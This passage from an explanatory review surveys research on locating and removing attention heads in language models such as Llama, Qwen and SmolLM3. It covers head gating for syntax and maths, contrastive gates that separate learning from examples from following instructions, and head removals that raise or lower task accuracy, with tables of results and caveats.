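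Heads that facilitate a task in every fit are better candidates for removal. Llama 3.1 8B has about 14 such heads for syntax and about 260 for maths. But ten fits can't reveal every sufficient subset. The rule is also an idealization, because a complete subset might work badly if interfering heads are still on.

Such a removal would be more selective if different tasks shared fewer heads. *K-MSHC* (2025) looks for minimal sufficient sets of heads and finds that the strongest heads for grammar, arithmetic checks and word problems overlap very little, even between the two numerical tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. Of the 17 components shared by all six, 14 were feed-forward layers and only three were heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text. This is encouraging for selective removal, although two tasks can share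 many heads that the other four don't use.

### Forgetting the examples but keeping the instruction

Fitting gates to a task doesn't separate its parts. To give the opposite of a word after ten solved examples, a model has to work out from the examples that the task is opposites, and then produce one. Nam and colleagues therefore developed a contrastive version, which trains a single set of gates to keep one form of a task ($D_R$) and forget another ($D_F$). Apart from the push towards closing gates, it minimizes

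$$-\sum_{(x,y) \in D_R} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y) \in D_F} \log P(y \mid x; G).$$

They used six one-word tasks: opposites, capitalizing, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each task came in two forms, one with ten solved examples and one with a written instruction plus a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the sixth, so the gates could not simply suppress one task's answers.

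With the gates trained to forget learning from examples, accuracy on ten-example prompts for the new task fell to zero. Accuracy with instructions mostly stayed well above zero. Training the gates in the other direction had a similar effect in reverse. On singular to plural, accuracy (%) was:

| Gates trained to forget | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | 98 |
| Following instructions | 92 | 0 |
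| Learning from examples | 0 | 21 |

The result in the second row is very selective, but the one in the third isn't, because most of the ability to follow the instruction disappeared too. Performance with instructions held up on three of the six tasks when the gates suppressed learning from examples, and performance with examples held up on four when they suppressed instruction following. Only two tasks, English to French and past tense, held up in both directions and so show a clean double dissociation, while opposites held up in neither.

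The instruction prompt is also much shorter than the other form and still includes one example, so some of the gates may respond to the prompt's length or layout rather than to how the model learns what to do. As with SCALPEL, a score of zero may mean that the gated model suppresses an answer it could still work out. Since every answer is a single word, the test can't show whether the model could still write or reason. The gates can also be partly open, so these results don't translate directly into a list of heads to delete.

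### Why maths needs many heads and fails without a few

In Llama 3.1 8B, about a quarter of all heads facilitated maths in every fit. Yet removing five heads from the chat version of the same model cut its GSM8K score by about half. These results are compatible because a facilitation score measures how firmly a gate stays open, not how much the skill depends on the head.

The gates for maths were trained on whole written solutions, which include ordinary English and mathematical notation as well as calculations. A head counts as facilitating if it helps the model predict that text. Hundreds of heads could each help a little, while L16H21 and L15H13 fetch the numbers for the calculations.

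Small losses can also build up over a long solution, as they may have done when Sok and colleagues pruned Qwen3 4B. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets all the steps of a 30-step solution right 74% of the time. If removing heads lowers the rate per step to 95%, the rate for the whole solution falls to 21%.

Needing many heads makes a skill more fragile if the model has no substitutes for them. The subsets of heads that suffice for syntax have few heads in common, so removing a few heads is likely to leave at least one subset intact. The subsets that suffice for maths all share a large group of heads, and removing any head in that group affects every subset.

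*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. Masking 50 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average score on school maths problems in four languages from 60.7% to 42.0%, while its reading comprehension score in three languages fell only from 31.7 to 30.2. However, the maths score fell by 6 points in English and by 34 in Swahili, so the random heads may have mattered as much for the language as for the maths. Masking 50 heads selected for their role in multilingual retrieval lowered the maths average to 2.5% and reading comprehension to 18.7.

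### Single heads whose removal improves maths scores

If some heads interfere with a task, switching them off should improve the model's performance on it. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) zeroed heads one at a time in four layers of four models and tested each version on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing one head from layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%.

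That subject has only 38 problems, so the gain is four to six more correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues also picked this combination of head and subject from 336 using the same problems. With so many candidates, some would show large gains by chance.

Their results for layer 21 of the same model show what happened to the other subjects. All figures are accuracy in %.

| Head removed | Geometry | Intermediate algebra | Counting and probability | Precalculus | Prealgebra | Number theory | Algebra |
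|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 79 | 89 | 91 |
| Head 4 | 51 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 78 | 81 | 88 |
| Head 7 | 61 | 60 | 66 | 59 | 82 | 89 | 92 |
| Head 9 | 54 | 57 | 82 | 59 | 83 | 87 | 90 |

Removing head 7 improved geometry by 12 points but lowered precalculus by 7, and the model solved only seven more of the 500 problems overall. In three of the four models, zeroing head 3 in the first layer reduced performance almost to nothing, much as removing the universal heads did in the Llama models.

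Nguyen and colleagues trained a small system on 1,500 problems to predict which head to switch off for a given question, then tested it on new problems from the MATH and GSM8K test sets. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The system beat both ordinary sampling and random choices from a list of promising heads for nearly every number of attempts, with the largest advantage at one to four. The best head to remove is therefore partly predictable from the question, and the gains are not entirely due to luck. However, the test did not evaluate any single removal across the new problems. The chosen head changes from question to question, so deleting one permanently would not give the same benefit.

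### Gains that held on unseen questions

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* tested fixed removals more carefully. For each task, its search zeroed every head individually on one set of questions and kept the ten whose removal helped most. It then tried every combination of up to three of these, fixed the best one, and measured it on separate questions. Accuracy (%) on the separate questions changed as follows:

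| Task (number of test questions) | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| MBPP, coding (500) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (3,270) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a text (10,042) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |

All 12 scores rose, which would be very unlikely by chance. The coding gains in SmolLM3 and Qwen are less certain individually, because they amount to only eight or nine more solved problems. The study didn't determine what the removed heads do. SmolLM3 may calculate better without them, or it may just format its answers more often as the scoring program expects.

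*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their estimated contribution to code completion. Zeroing a few heads with extreme scores, whether positive or negative, raised accuracy, but accuracy collapsed once 100 to 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the task and model. Removing heads at random, by contrast, lowered accuracy gradually. The paper suggests that the early gains come from ending a competition between circuits. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han et al., 2025) also reports that suppressing heads outside a task's group can improve performance on that task.

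### What the gain costs elsewhere

A head that interferes with one task may be there because another task depends on it. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* proves that this can happen in a model with one attention layer and three heads. The model learns two tasks whose inputs share a feature $U$. The correct weight on $U$ is 0 for task A and some other number, say 2, for task B. The model cannot distinguish the tasks, so it has to use the same weight for both.

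| Situation | Weight on $U$ | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A alone | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Best for B alone | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After training on both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After removing the head that carries $U$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Training reaches the best possible compromise between tasks A and B. The proof shows that, from small random starting weights, gradient descent puts each feature almost entirely into one head. Each task also has a useful feature of its own. Removing the head that contains $U$ makes A perfect and B four times worse only if that head contains neither of these two features, which happens with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.

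The 12 gains may have come with losses on other tasks, because the study didn't test whether its removals harmed the language models elsewhere. Bair and colleagues' single-head results show how large such a loss can be. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing L0H14 raised Arithmetic from 68.3% to 70.5% but lowered MMLU by 36.7 points. A search that looked only at Arithmetic could select this removal as an improvement.

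Removing heads can also do little harm to a model's other abilities. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models' tendency to favour whatever the prompt mentions, even if it is irrelevant. Masking 2–4% of heads strongly reduced this tendency, while masking the same number of random heads barely changed it. Accuracy on questions with added context rose by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models. Without the context, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, mostly in the base models. The versions trained to follow instructions kept almost all of their accuracy.
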